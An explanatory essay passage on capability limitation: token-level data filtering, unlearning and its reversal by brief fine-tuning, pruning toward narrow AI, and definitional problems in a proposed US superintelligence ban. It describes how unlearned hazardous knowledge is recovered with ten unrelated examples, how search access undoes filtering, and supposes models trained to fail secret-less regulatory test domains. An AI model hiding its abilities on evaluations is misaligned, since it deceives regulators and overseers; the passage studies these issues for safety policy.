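Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, and it harmed other abilities less. The method worked better on larger models. On the largest, it had the same effect on medical ability as making training about 7,000 times less efficient.

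Filtering is impractical for a model that already exists, so other researchers try unlearning, which means making a trained model forget some of what it learned. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on ordinary text about the same. One model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%.

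Despite these excellent figures, the model still had the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous ability by training the model on ten unrelated examples. Those examples couldn't have taught it biology, so unlearning must have hidden the knowledge more than removed it. Filtering the training data seems much better for this reason, but developers must decide what to remove before an expensive training run.

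All these methods remove a few subjects from a general model. Making a narrow tool means keeping one subject and removing nearly everything else, which is harder. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) identifies two obstacles. The first is that some narrow skills are very hard to learn without broad training. The paper shows this with artificial tasks in which a network has to work out whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

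Suppose the set has eight bits. Getting seven of them right doesn't help predict the answer, because the eighth can always reverse it, so a network that trains only on this task can learn almost nothing from a partial solution. A network that also practises on the first four bits and the last four has two easier tasks to learn first, and it can combine their answers. If one half has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, the total is odd. In the experiments, networks learned composite tasks much faster when they trained on a mixture of simple and composite ones.

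The second obstacle arises when a developer tries to make a narrow model by pruning a general one. Michaud and colleagues found that skills are often spread across parts of the network that also do other jobs, so pruning tends to remove too much or too little. It could still produce better narrow models than distilling a large model into a small one. The researchers also tried extra training that gathers the wanted skill into fewer parts before pruning.

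Keeping a system narrow can also weaken the ability it is meant to have. In experiments by Hassid and colleagues, the network trained only on worked maths solutions did worse even at maths than the one with broad pretraining, though training on more mathematics might close part of that gap. Nobody has yet extracted world-class mathematical ability from a general model and shown that the resulting system can do little else.

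### Whether a reasoner could work out what is missing

Deleting knowledge is less useful if a system can rediscover it, which depends on the kind of knowledge. A theorem follows from axioms, so a strong prover can find a deleted theorem again, and AI systems have found many proofs that were not in any training data. Removing a branch of mathematics from such a system's training data might slow it down but probably wouldn't keep it ignorant for long.

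Many facts about the world cannot be deduced from general principles. For example, a stretch of DNA 50 letters long is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, because each place can hold any of four letters. A reasoner that has never seen the sequence might use related ones to narrow the choice, but to identify it, the reasoner would need a source, an experiment or a very good model of the biology.

Much dangerous knowledge lies in between. A skilled programmer who had never read about computer security could still find flaws in software, because the flaws are in the code and the programmer can test ideas at once. Growing a virus requires practical details that people learned through years of laboratory work. Filtering should therefore protect better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. It should also protect better when a model has no internet access, because an agent with a search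 engine can look up what was filtered out.

### Where the law would draw the line

These methods are used only if developers choose to use them. A law could require developers to do so, or it could ban the most general systems and still allow narrow ones. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in the United States, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

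Sanders and Casar described the systems their bill would ban in two ways that month. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement of the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and did not mention modification. Both also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow.

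The difference could decide whether products already on the market are legal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as AGI. A model that matches experts in physics, programming and forecasting arguably matches human performance across a broad range of domains, but much less clearly exceeds it in most of them.

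A regulator testing the first part of the definition would need a list of domains and a standard of human performance, and both are open to dispute. Suppose a list has ten domains, four of them branches of mathematics, and a model beats humans in those four, in physics and in programming. The model is illegal because it beats humans in six domains out of ten. If the list counts mathematics as one domain, the model beats humans in three out of seven and is legal. The result also depends on whether "human" means an average adult, a professional or the best person in the world.

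A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing the list and the standard in advance. Hernández-Orallo's method, which records how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty, would at least show whether the system's ability was broad. But once the list was public, developers might train a model to fail on a few of the listed domains, so some of the tests would have to stay secret.

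The second part of the definition is closer to what people fear but harder to test. Nobody can run a trial takeover, so testers have to rely on substitute tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network or planning a long project. Whether a model meets this part of the definition also depends on its access, because a model with no outside connections may be able to plan an attack but carry it out only once someone connects it.

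The clause about modification addresses a weakness in the other proposals, because a narrow system provides little safety if anyone can quickly broaden it. "Easily" is vague, but a regulator could replace it with a limit on data and computing power, and have testers try to restore the missing abilities within that limit. The unlearned model that recovered after ten examples would fail any sensible version of this test. The models in *Deep Ignorance* might pass a version that allowed 10,000 steps of training, as long as the testers couldn't give the models the missing documents.

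A ban on development also has to apply before anyone can test the finished system. The EU's AI Act deals with a similar problem by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate that number in advance, but it measures the amount of training, not its breadth. A theorem prover trained with enough computation could exceed the threshold, while an efficient general model could stay below it. For a law that tries to separate narrow from general AI, the number is more useful for deciding which systems to examine than which to ban.

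Some people would object to the ban even if the line were clear. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called it a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Supporters of narrow AI can reply that specialised systems would provide many of the same benefits. That is probably true for problems with a clear task and plenty of data, like designing a drug for a known target. For research that draws on many fields, the record of general models in 2026 suggests that keeping AI narrow would mean giving up significant benefits.
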